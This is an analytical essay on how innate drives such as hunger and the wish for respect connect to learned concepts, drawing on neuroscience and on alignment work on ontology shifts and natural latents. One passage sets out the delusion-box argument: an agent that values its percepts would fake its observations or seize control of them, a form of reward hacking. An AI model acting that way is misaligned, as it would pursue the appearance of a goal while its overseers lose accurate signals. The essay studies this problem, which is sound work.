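# How innate drives such as hunger and the wish for social acceptance connect to learned world models

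## Innate drives, learned world models and the gap between them

An innate drive is a genetically specified tendency to find some states rewarding or aversive. Hunger is the textbook example, and the wish for social acceptance is probably another, though it is harder to define. A world model is the internal structure an animal uses to predict and imagine its surroundings, and the animal has to learn most of it during its life. Ordinary desires involve both, because people want specific things, such as a particular meal or a certain person's good opinion, and can only want them through concepts they have learned. How an innate drive comes to act on ideas learned later is a problem in both neuroscience and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies systems that learn from reward.

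A hungry person remembers a friend's description of a restaurant a few streets away, where she has never eaten. The idea appeals to her and she gets her coat, although she can't see or smell any food. She is acting on a thought that she has put together from what she knows about streets, menus, opening hours and her friend's taste in noodles.

The other case comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research and then neuroscience. An acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks you are stupid. The remark hurts, even though she did not use the word and her tone may have been pleasant. To be hurt by it, you need to understand grammar, know a fair amount about politics, and have some idea of what a person like Rita takes for granted.

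Neither restaurants nor Rita can have figured in the evolution of the drives concerned. Restaurants are far too recent, and Rita is one person.

### Why animals pursue stand-ins for reproduction

Natural selection preserves traits that lead to more descendants, but most of what animals visibly seek is food, warmth, sex and a good position in the group. These are reproductive proxies, which an animal seeks by nature because they tended to go with reproduction among its ancestors.

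Part of the reason is timing. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal is a number that fixed machinery produces to score the present state or thought, and a learning system adjusts itself to do more of whatever preceded high numbers. If an animal's only reward came from reproducing, the first would arrive in adulthood, if at all, and a few more might follow. Thousands of meals, escapes and quarrels would precede each one, with nothing to show which of them had helped. According to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, by the time an animal could learn from such a signal, it would be dead or failing to mate. Food and warmth, by contrast, provide rewards every day. Play and exploration, which the essay also counts among the innate rewards, are rewarding long before the skills they build are useful.

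No engineer supplies an animal with its reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to situations. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers that evolution must have produced preferences of some kind inside the organism. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already given that idea a mathematical form. Let R be a reward function, and let F be a fitness function, which scores a whole life for something like reproductive success. An agent lives in one of the environments that its kind may meet, learning all the while from R, and h is the life history that results. The best reward function is then

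R* = argmax_R E[F(h)],

which is to say the R whose learners end up fittest on average. Nothing in this definition requires R* to resemble F, or to mention offspring at all. R has to be available moment by moment, while F may only be known when the life is over. What matters is that this particular learner, with its limits and its short life, picks up behaviour from R that scores well on F.

An animal learns to get more reward within its lifetime, while mutation and selection change what counts as reward more slowly, over generations. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness. The paper argues that evolution produces this alignment slowly and without a clear end point, because the rewards that individuals pursue also keep evolving. Because biologists can hardly observe this process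 in real animals, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) reports a simulation in which agents inherit a mutated copy of a parent's reward function, learn from it while they live, and die of age or hunger. No central procedure selects which agents reproduce. Such a simulation shows that the two-speed account is definite enough to run as a program, but it cannot establish which rewards real animals inherited.

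Natural selection produces animals that act on their proxies whether or not those proxies still serve reproduction. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who think of organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". The wiki uses taste as an example. If taste buds worked to maximise fitness, a person whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

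Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people plan decades ahead. Someone who found the idea of many descendants attractive could pursue it without waiting for feedback, much as people save for a retirement they have never experienced. Byrnes argues in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) that selection did not attach reward to the idea itself because each person has to learn it, and genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Some people never form the idea. Other researchers dispute that genes are so limited. If they are, they also cannot link hunger directly to the idea of a restaurant, since that idea is learned too.

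Appealing to evolution does not remove that obstacle. Some theories derive reward from set points, the levels to which the body works to return variables it regulates. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these theories still need an evolutionary explanation of where the set points came from. Relying on evolution for this is reasonable, but it only explains why hunger exists. We still need to explain why a hungry person takes an interest in a particular restaurant they have never visited.

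### A learner and its steering circuits

Any world model has an ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Ontologies differ between people and change over a person's life. A physicist's ontology includes electrons and a toddler's does not, although both people get hungry. Much of a world model also consists of latent variables, which are quantities inferred rather than observed directly. Rita's opinion of you is a latent variable, because you can only guess it from her words and face. The quality of the food in the unvisited restaurant is another.

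Byrnes proposes that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that it starts without knowledge of the world and acquires all its concepts within a lifetime. On his view, signals from the cortex at first improve the animal's fitness no more often than chance would. He compares the cortex to an artificial neural network whose connection strengths start at random values, and to a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until somebody writes to it.

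Byrnes distinguishes this idea from the old doctrine of the blank slate. On his account, the genes supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and settings such as the speed of learning in each region. Fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch. Learned behaviour can even be innate in the everyday sense. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird sings by trial and error until its brainstem recognises the song as good, and the result is typical of its species. The example has the same structure as his whole theory, in which a fixed system judges what a learning system does.

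He estimates that the learner, or Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain), the cerebellum, the hippocampus and other regions. He calls the remainder, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It holds genetically specified circuits and works from birth. Some of these circuits produce behaviour on their own. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. Other circuits send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger and making food more rewarding, while also lowering fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

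The steering circuits receive their own sensory input. The superior colliculus in the brainstem, for example, processes visual input separately from the visual cortex and detects motion, faces and threats. The circuits can also change somewhat with experience. Byrnes cites one in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. But this change adjusts only a single setting, which can't represent a concept such as a restaurant.

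Byrnes presents all of this as a hypothesis. He finds it hard to say how many neuroscientists would agree, since few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He names the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter of the idea as it applies to the cortex. He expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and from Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science. His evidence includes the broad similarity of cortical tissue across regions that do very different jobs, and work on newborns, whose movements some researchers attribute mainly to structures below the cortex. He says he is persuaded most by how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the brain. This gives him a fair reason to keep pursuing the theory, but it is rather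 weak evidence for anyone else. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to the theory, describes it as "far from validated in its details".

The problem of linking innate drives to learned concepts does not depend on the strong version of the hypothesis. Even if babies are born with some concepts in the cortex, perhaps of faces or of things that move by themselves, they still have to learn what a restaurant is and who Rita is.

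### The grounding problem

To make Rita's remark sting, a steering circuit is supposed to respond to your understanding of it, which is a pattern of activity somewhere in the cortex. But the pattern has no label by which a fixed circuit could identify it, and its location depends on what you happened to learn and when. Two people who both know Rita presumably represent her with different sets of neurons, and either of them might never have met her. Nothing could therefore specify before birth which neurons the circuit should respond to.

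Saying that the genes wire the right neurons to the drive restates what needs explaining. If the brain learns the connection instead, it needs a signal that arrives, at least some of the time, when somebody has slighted you and doesn't arrive when nobody has. A steering circuit that supplies this signal must already have some way to tell slights from ordinary conversation, and that ability also needs explaining. Byrnes says he has trouble finding good discussions of where such teaching signals come from. Any theory of the link has to identify the signal and explain how machinery without the concept of a slight could produce it.

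Byrnes describes this as a kind of symbol grounding problem. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who used it for a slightly different problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself. A computer program manipulates symbols by their shape alone, and any meaning they have is in the heads of the people who interpret them. Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries. He proposed grounding symbols in the senses. Some symbols name categories that the system can recognise through feature detectors, a few of them innate and most of them learned, and other symbols get their meaning by combining these. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes, and who knows that a zebra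 is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

Harnad's problem is how a symbol connects to the things in the world that it stands for. A brain that built its concepts from sensory input has arguably made that connection already, and Harnad himself held that neural networks escape the problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. The hungry person's idea of the restaurant is grounded by Harnad's standards. She has never seen the place, but she can find it by combining ideas she already has, as his reader does with the zebra. The connection between that idea and her hunger remains unexplained, because knowing what a thing is does not make it attractive. Grounding here means linking a drive to the right learned concepts.

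Harnad wrote that evolution could hardly anticipate all the categories people may need to identify, so people must learn most of them from experience. This is why there is a gap between innate drives and learned concepts.

### What the body can and cannot measure

The gap is narrower for hunger than for respect. Animals sense a shortage of energy through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, and they taste what they eat. A steering circuit with no concept of a restaurant can therefore score a visit to one once the food is in the mouth, and learning can work backwards from that score to the thoughts that led to the visit. But past visits can't explain why a restaurant attracts a hungry person who has never eaten there. It also remains unclear how a shortage of energy, which carries no information about noodles, leads someone to want noodles in particular.

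When Rita's opinion of you falls, no organ in your body measures the change, and you hear only an ordinary sentence about politics. A listener who knew less about Rita would hear no slight in it. The slight exists for you only as a latent variable in your world model, and the gap separates it from the circuits that would have to respond. In a similar example from the Asterisk essay, the author feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires, although the steering circuits behind the shame have no representation of a scientist or of admiration.

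One way to avoid this problem is to deny that there is any innate drive for approval. People may learn to value a good opinion because those who think well of them tend to feed and help them. Rita's remark would then matter for much the same reason as the restaurant. Byrnes thinks the drive is innate, partly because well-liked people receive deference and help, so natural selection could have favored it. This argument makes an innate drive plausible but doesn't show that anyone has one.

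Whether or not people have an innate drive for approval, one question is how a steering circuit comes to respond to one learned concept and not to another. Another is which terms should describe a drive's goal. A sweet taste or low blood sugar is easy to specify, but neither is quite what a hungry person has in mind when she goes out for food. "Being respected" is closer to what people care about, but it belongs to an ontology that each person had to learn. A description in terms of physics would not depend on anyone's learned concepts, and would work only if someone could say which arrangements of matter amount to one person thinking well of another.

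## Defining values by physical facts

Defining a drive's goal in physical terms is appealing because nothing a hungry person cares about can change without a physical change. The same is true of respect, since if Rita stops thinking well of you, something in her brain has changed. A complete enough physical description would therefore determine whether a drive's goal had been met.

Researchers usually state a goal of this kind as a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. They must then choose terms to describe those states. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) gives a good reason to choose physical terms, although he ends up doubting that they will help. He imagines a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It encourages compassion and churchgoing,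 then learns that souls don't exist, which makes its goal meaningless. Tegmark thinks this could happen to any goal stated in present human concepts, and that only goals stated in purely physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, would be sure to stay well defined as the machine learned more.

A value defined by facts about the world also gives a person no reason to fake the sensations that normally come with satisfying it. In Tegmark's example, natural selection reduced the danger of starving partly by giving people a taste for sweet food, which they now satisfy with diet sodas. If their goal were instead for their bodies to absorb a certain amount of usable energy, a diet soda would contribute almost nothing to it, however sweet it tasted. Likewise, a person who wants Rita to respect her gains nothing from a drug that produces the feeling of being respected.

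### Diamond, dinner and respect

Defining a value by physical facts works best for something like diamond. *diamond maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, poses the problem of specifying an agent that makes as much diamond as possible with practically unlimited computing power. It counts a carbon atom as diamond when covalent bonds join it to exactly four other carbon atoms, and defines a carbon atom as a nucleus of six protons with any number of neutrons. Utility is roughly the total time carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. The goal is defined this precisely to set aside the complexity of human values and see which difficulties remain.

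Hunger is much harder to define in physical terms. Counting glucose molecules isn't enough, because fat and protein also feed people, and a body short of food can keep its blood sugar fairly steady for a while by drawing on reserves. The definition also has to pick out a particular body, since sugar in someone else's stomach doesn't feed it. A list of atoms can't do that, because the body exchanges atoms with its surroundings whenever it eats or breathes. Physiologists can simply refer to "energy reserves", but a definition in terms of particles would have to cover every form of stored energy that this body's chemistry can use and exclude energy it can't use, such as the energy in swallowed wood.

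Defining hunger by physical facts is tedious, but I don't think it's hopeless. A physiologist could probably write a tolerable definition in terms of cells, organs and molecules.

A definition of hunger's goal in physical terms would apply to every member of the species. But it would miss part of what a hungry person wants, because an intravenous drip could satisfy it completely, and few people would choose a drip over a meal.

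Social acceptance has no known physical definition, even an approximate one. If Rita respects you, her respect is a pattern in her brain whose form depends on what she has learned, and another person's equal respect may be a quite different pattern. Nobody has found an arrangement of molecules common to all the brains that respect somebody. These patterns do share a role, in that people who have them tend to defer to you, help you and believe what you say. But "defer" and "help" are no easier to define physically than "respect" is. The physical facts about Rita may well determine whether she respects you, but only someone who already has the concept of respect could work out the answer from them.

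### Length, representation and replacement

Critics of physical definitions may object that the definition is too long to write, that the agent may not represent the world in physical terms, or that scientists may later replace the physics.

Tegmark also objects that the definition would be too long. A function that scored the goodness of every arrangement of the universe's particles would have to cover more than a googolplex of them (1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). Most of these arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has any experience to judge them by. Some functions of the particles, such as entropy, are short, but he finds none that is both definable and desirable. However, he is discussing a final goal for the whole future. A hunger drive never has to rank universes without planets, so the objection is weaker against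 a physical definition of hunger, though it seems to me decisive against one of social acceptance.

 

That complaint doesn't apply to diamond, which can be defined in a sentence, but the problem of representation still does. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the positions of planets. It predicted their paths accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. A goal stated in terms of forces would have corresponded to nothing in that network. In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the kind of model the network learned depended on how much of the past it could use. With long stretches of past positions, it learned a model based on the geometry of whole orbits, like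 Kepler's, and with short ones it learned a model based on forces, like Newton's. Two networks that predict the same planets well can therefore have different ontologies.

The difficulty is worst for AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its sensations, and gives more weight to shorter programs. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the reference site Arbital, points out that there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in an arbitrary program. The program's output is legible because it has to match what arrives from a camera, but its inner workings could have any format. A more realistic agent would use several levels of description, such as an aeroplane's wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Switching to a more efficient way of representing diamond could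 upset its goal long before it made any discovery in physics.

To isolate the remaining complaint, replacement, Arbital describes a version of AIXI called AIXI-atomic. Its designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so it can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible classical atoms. Diamonds are easy to count in any such universe. In the real universe, however, experiments would show quantum effects that no ordinary arrangement of classical atoms explains. The agent's simplest remaining hypothesis would be that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. AIXI-atomic would then choose its actions for their effect on the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer, and there's no reason to expect those actions to produce diamonds in the real one.

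A person would simply decide that carbon atoms had turned out to be nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it also has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts towards diamond. The article compares this with asking how far chimpanzees count as persons, where knowing all the facts about their brains doesn't settle how much to care. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, who researches how to extend concepts to new cases, similarly says that a car in a new colour is trivially still a car, but that it can be very unclear what to do after an extreme change of ontology.

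### De Blanc's translation between ontologies

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to turn rebinding into a calculation. His opening example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects, and the agent can't evaluate its goal until it is translated into the new model's terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

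He works with very simple ontologies, each with a finite number of hidden states. At every step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. The old ontology is O₀, the new one is O₁, and the utility function U is defined only on the states of O₀.

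De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, sending one new state to several old states with different probabilities. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, which gives a new utility function U∘φ. To find a good φ, he also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, translate the present state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. Following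 his verbal description, φ and φ⁻¹ should minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(His printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms that doesn't fit the matrix dimensions.) All of this depends only on the structure of the two models, not on their labels.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that there are five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points and kept the best map. The table gives that map, the utilities that follow from it and, for comparison, the utilities if the goal had been to stand at the old third location.

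| New location | Old location under φ | Utility, goal at right end | Utility, goal at old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would have guessed. The ends of the corridor translate well between the two models because each has its own sensor reading, but the middle locations translate less reliably. If the agent steps right from location 3 in the new model, it will certainly arrive at location 4. Translating into the old model and back gives location 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and puts nearly half the probability on the right end. De Blanc describes the round trip between ontologies as nearly recovering the initial information, but this overstates the result for location 3, which returns to itself with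 probability 0.276.

Hunger resembles the end of the corridor because the body has sensors that respond to it fairly directly. Rita's respect is more like the middle because no sensor reading is unique to it, so a translation has to rely on how the respect connects with everything else.

De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, covers one class of ontologies and takes too much computation for large ones. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. The method also needs an initial ontology that the programmer understands well enough to assign utilities by hand. An animal that learns its concepts from scratch has no such starting point unless its genes provide one.

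### Matching a specification to a learned model

Bill Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from an agent that has yet to learn its model. He distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows it completely, as in chess, they can program both the model and the utility function from the start. If the designer knows nothing about it, they cannot define a utility function over the model. The physical world falls in between, because the designer knows something about it, but it is too complex and changeable for them to program a model of it in advance.

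For that middle case, Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as a specification and having the agent search its learned model for something that fits. If the goal were for John Smith to be healthy, the specification might include his name and address, a physical description and pictures, and the agent would look for a person in its model who matched. Hibbard thinks people probably do something similar, learning a model of the world and then binding parts of it, such as the part that represents their mother, to their motivations.

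Once the agent has a match, it computes the utility of its history h, the record of its actions and observations, as

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where q is the learned model and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. In words, the agent works out what the hidden part of the world has probably been doing and averages the utility over the possibilities. The inputs are still observations and actions, but the thing that gets the score is a state of the modelled world.

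Defining an agent's values by physical facts can give it a reason not to deceive itself. Hibbard tests this with a delusion box, a device imagined by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. In one of his two examples, the agent can observe a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the variable's present value. By observing the variable, it can predict three steps in every four and guess the other correctly half the time, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With the delusion box on, it can no longer follow the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. The argument depends on the environment remaining partly unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a wholly predictable environment,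 an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observation. He also gives only examples, without a general proof for a broad class of agents.

The larger gap is that Hibbard declines to discuss how the matching would work and assumes that suitable algorithms exist. In his other example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and he built the environment so that exactly one variable fits. In a richer model several might fit, or none, and an agent that found none would fail or keep learning in case one turned up. One can imagine a usable specification for hunger, perhaps "whatever tends to come before this change in the blood", but it is much harder to think of one for respect, and genes can't include a picture of Rita. Hibbard's scheme therefore identifies exactly where the grounding problem arises in the design but doesn't solve it.

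### What learned concepts point to

If the match succeeds and the agent finds the right variable, there is still the question of what that variable stands for, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raises in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He starts by observing that people mostly value latent variables in their own world models. They care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound. They don't care directly about molecules, and they had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Yet they want those values satisfied in reality. Someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't merely want to believe it, and may also care about the happiness of strangers she will never meet or think about.

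People can value things that exist only in their models of the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. There are no ghosts, so he thinks asking whether the world satisfies her value is a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, if any do, and what "correspond" would mean. This affects anyone who tries to help her, because a helper who adopts her model will also adopt its mistakes, but a better model may contain nothing that her values apply to.

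Wentworth thinks some concepts can carry over between very different world models. "Tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree is informative about others. He later developed this idea into a theory of natural latents, variables that different minds should be able to recover from the same world. He also shows why people can act on values they could never fully evaluate. If utility is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ), one for each thing valued, and a decision affects only X₃, a person only needs to compare f(X₃) under each option.

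Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, who separates several difficulties that the essay runs together. One is that people lack the processing power to apply their values to a whole world, so it is unclear what a better evaluation of those values would be. Another is that many different sets of values are consistent with the same behaviour. A third is the mismatch between ontologies, which he illustrates with depression. People speak of depression as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying cause. A helper might understand all the symptoms and their links but have no variable for depression. It shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is cured, and it would help poorly if it went back to the cruder model of a single condition.

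Demski doubts that translation is the right remedy, because a good translation may not exist. He suggests judging the helper from the point of view of the person being helped. Someone can believe that a brilliant psychiatrist tracks depression better than she does, without sharing the psychiatrist's concepts. The helper should use the models that, by her own standards, best track what she cares about. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require the two to agree on what exists. However, it relies heavily on her standards for what makes one model better than another. If she had built her whole morality around her ancestors' ghosts, she might not trust her own reaction to learning that there were none.

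Respect, like depression, may not correspond to any single quantity in a person's head. For example, Rita may defer to you at work, make fun of you to her sister and lend you money without hesitation. You would still want her respect, and people seem to manage perfectly well with such wants.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* compares the problem with de Blanc's crisis and sketches a formal answer. The agent starts with a loose, fixed ontology, and its rewards are defined over the states of that ontology. Every detailed hypothesis it may later adopt comes with a map ι from the hypothesis's states to those of the fixed ontology, so the reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). De Blanc composes functions in the same way, but he has to search for the map after the crisis, whereas the reviewer's agent can only adopt hypotheses that already have one. This approach requires a fixed ontology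 that is supplied in advance and is loose enough to fit worlds nobody has yet imagined.

### Values over percepts alone

One way to avoid this problem is to define values over an agent's percepts, the signals that arrive through its senses, instead of over the world. Percepts keep the same form however the agent's theories change, so a utility function over them never needs translating, and its definition can be short. AIXI works this way, since its reward is one of its inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, the average reward an agent collects over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The approach does not require a reward input. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts.

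Values defined by observations don't distinguish a good state of the world from the appearance of one. As Arbital notes, an agent that values pictures of diamonds can put pictures in front of its camera. The technical research agenda of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the same objection to the intelligence measure, because the agents that score highest are likely to seize control of their own observations.

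Hibbard reports Ring and Orseau's argument that an agent would choose to use the delusion box. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be its average reward without the box, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). If r is 0.5, using the box is the better choice once p exceeds two thirds, and the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. Hibbard says the argument falls short of a complete proof, but he mentions the rats that James Olds and Peter Milner described in 1954, which neglected eating to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

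De Blanc rejects percept-only utility for artificial agents because their builders care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. A commenter on the Arbital article defends the approach, arguing that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and define diamond. On this view, an agent should learn what a word refers to from its perceptions, and the reference will adjust automatically as the agent's beliefs about physics change. This plausibly explains how concepts survive new theories, but not how an agent comes to care about what a concept refers to rather than the perceptions it learned the concept from.

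An animal's steering circuits can respond only to the signals that reach them, so the reward they compute has to be a function of those signals. De Blanc thinks that humans and other animals rely partly, but not entirely, on such reward. The desire for respect supports his view. Most people would rather not be mocked behind their backs, even if they never found out and no signal of the mockery reached the circuits that compute reward.

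## Defining values by concepts that different minds share

People usually describe what they want using concepts such as food, friends and respect, which lie somewhere between particles and percepts. A value defined with these concepts can be short and still refer to things in the world. But each person had to learn the concepts, so the definition only works for another learner who has formed the same ones.

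According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done much to develop, many kinds of learner in the same world tend to form roughly the same concepts. This isn't logically guaranteed, because learners with different ontologies can make the same predictions, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out about scientific theories. But Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to rule out everything else the word might mean, so the babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard it. The paper then works out what would guarantee that one learner's concept translates into another's.

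### Mediation and redundancy

Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that a learner uses to explain how they are related. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires Λ to account for everything the parts have in common, so that once you know Λ, seeing one part tells you nothing more about the other:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

Redundancy requires that either part be enough to work out Λ:

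Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Real cases rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error ε in each. For redundancy, this means that H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty that remain about Λ after you have seen one part. For mediation, they measure the error with the same divergence that de Blanc used to compare ontologies.

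Suppose you flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the rest. The halves carry information about each other, since 350 heads in X₁ would lead you to expect about 350 in X₂. Once you know the bias, X₁ no longer helps you predict X₂, so the bias mediates between them. The bias is also approximately redundant, because you can estimate it from either half alone. The share of heads in each half has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, so it will usually fall within 0.04 of the true bias.

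Other summaries of the flips meet only one of the conditions. A complete record of the first half mediates trivially, but you can't reconstruct it from the second half. You can easily tell from either half whether heads came up more often than tails, but that fact doesn't mediate. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 95 per cent of the time both produce a majority of heads, and the first half would still help you tell which coin you had.

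### Translating between two learners

The paper's main theorem is that if one latent Λ mediates between the parts, and either part alone reveals another latent Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. In the exact case, Λ′ can be computed from either part, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂), so these two quantities are always equal. They are also independent once you know Λ, because the parts are. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so knowing Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* reaches the same result by a different argument.

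Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for an example in which Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, finds the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. If she initially considers every bias equally likely, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias will have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

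Suppose Alice and Bob have learned different models of the same world. They agree on how to divide some piece of it into X₁ and X₂, they make the same predictions about both parts, and each has a latent that mediates between the parts. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction follows from the main theorem. The "only if" direction holds because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. A commenter on *Natural Latents* adds that the proof also requires Alice's latent to mediate, because otherwise a constant would qualify.

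Temperature is a good example of a concept that translates from one theory to another. In a gas at equilibrium, you can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk, and the detailed motions in well-separated chunks are otherwise nearly independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, which had to carry a goal about temperature over to a new theory of physics. If the old theory predicted the chunks correctly and the new one explains how they are related, temperature will be a function of the new theory's latents.

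Many things have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each of the two parts reveals some quantity with certainty and the parts are otherwise independent. According to discussion of an earlier post on *Natural Latents*, the exact case depends heavily on probabilities of exactly zero. Any natural latent useful in ordinary life will therefore have to be approximate.

### Energy and respect

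Wentworth and Lorell take their examples from physics and statistics, so applying the conditions to drives involves some guesswork. For shortage of energy, comparing the same body at two times works better than comparing two parts of the body, because one part alone may not reveal a shortage, as with blood sugar. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which some features persist over a period while everything else gets scrambled, and the persistent features form a natural latent between the beginning and the end. A person's fat reserves last from morning to afternoon, whereas her posture doesn't. But her height, age and illnesses last too, so the reserves don't mediate on their own, and the natural latent is the whole bundle of lasting features, with energy as one component.

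That may be enough for translation, because the main theorem only needs Alice's concept to be redundant, provided that Bob has a latent that mediates. Anyone who can fully explain what the morning body and the afternoon body have in common must therefore have the information about energy reserves. "Short of energy" adds a cut-off to those reserves, so it behaves like the median of Carol's flips, which is clear for most coins but doubtful for those near the cut-off.

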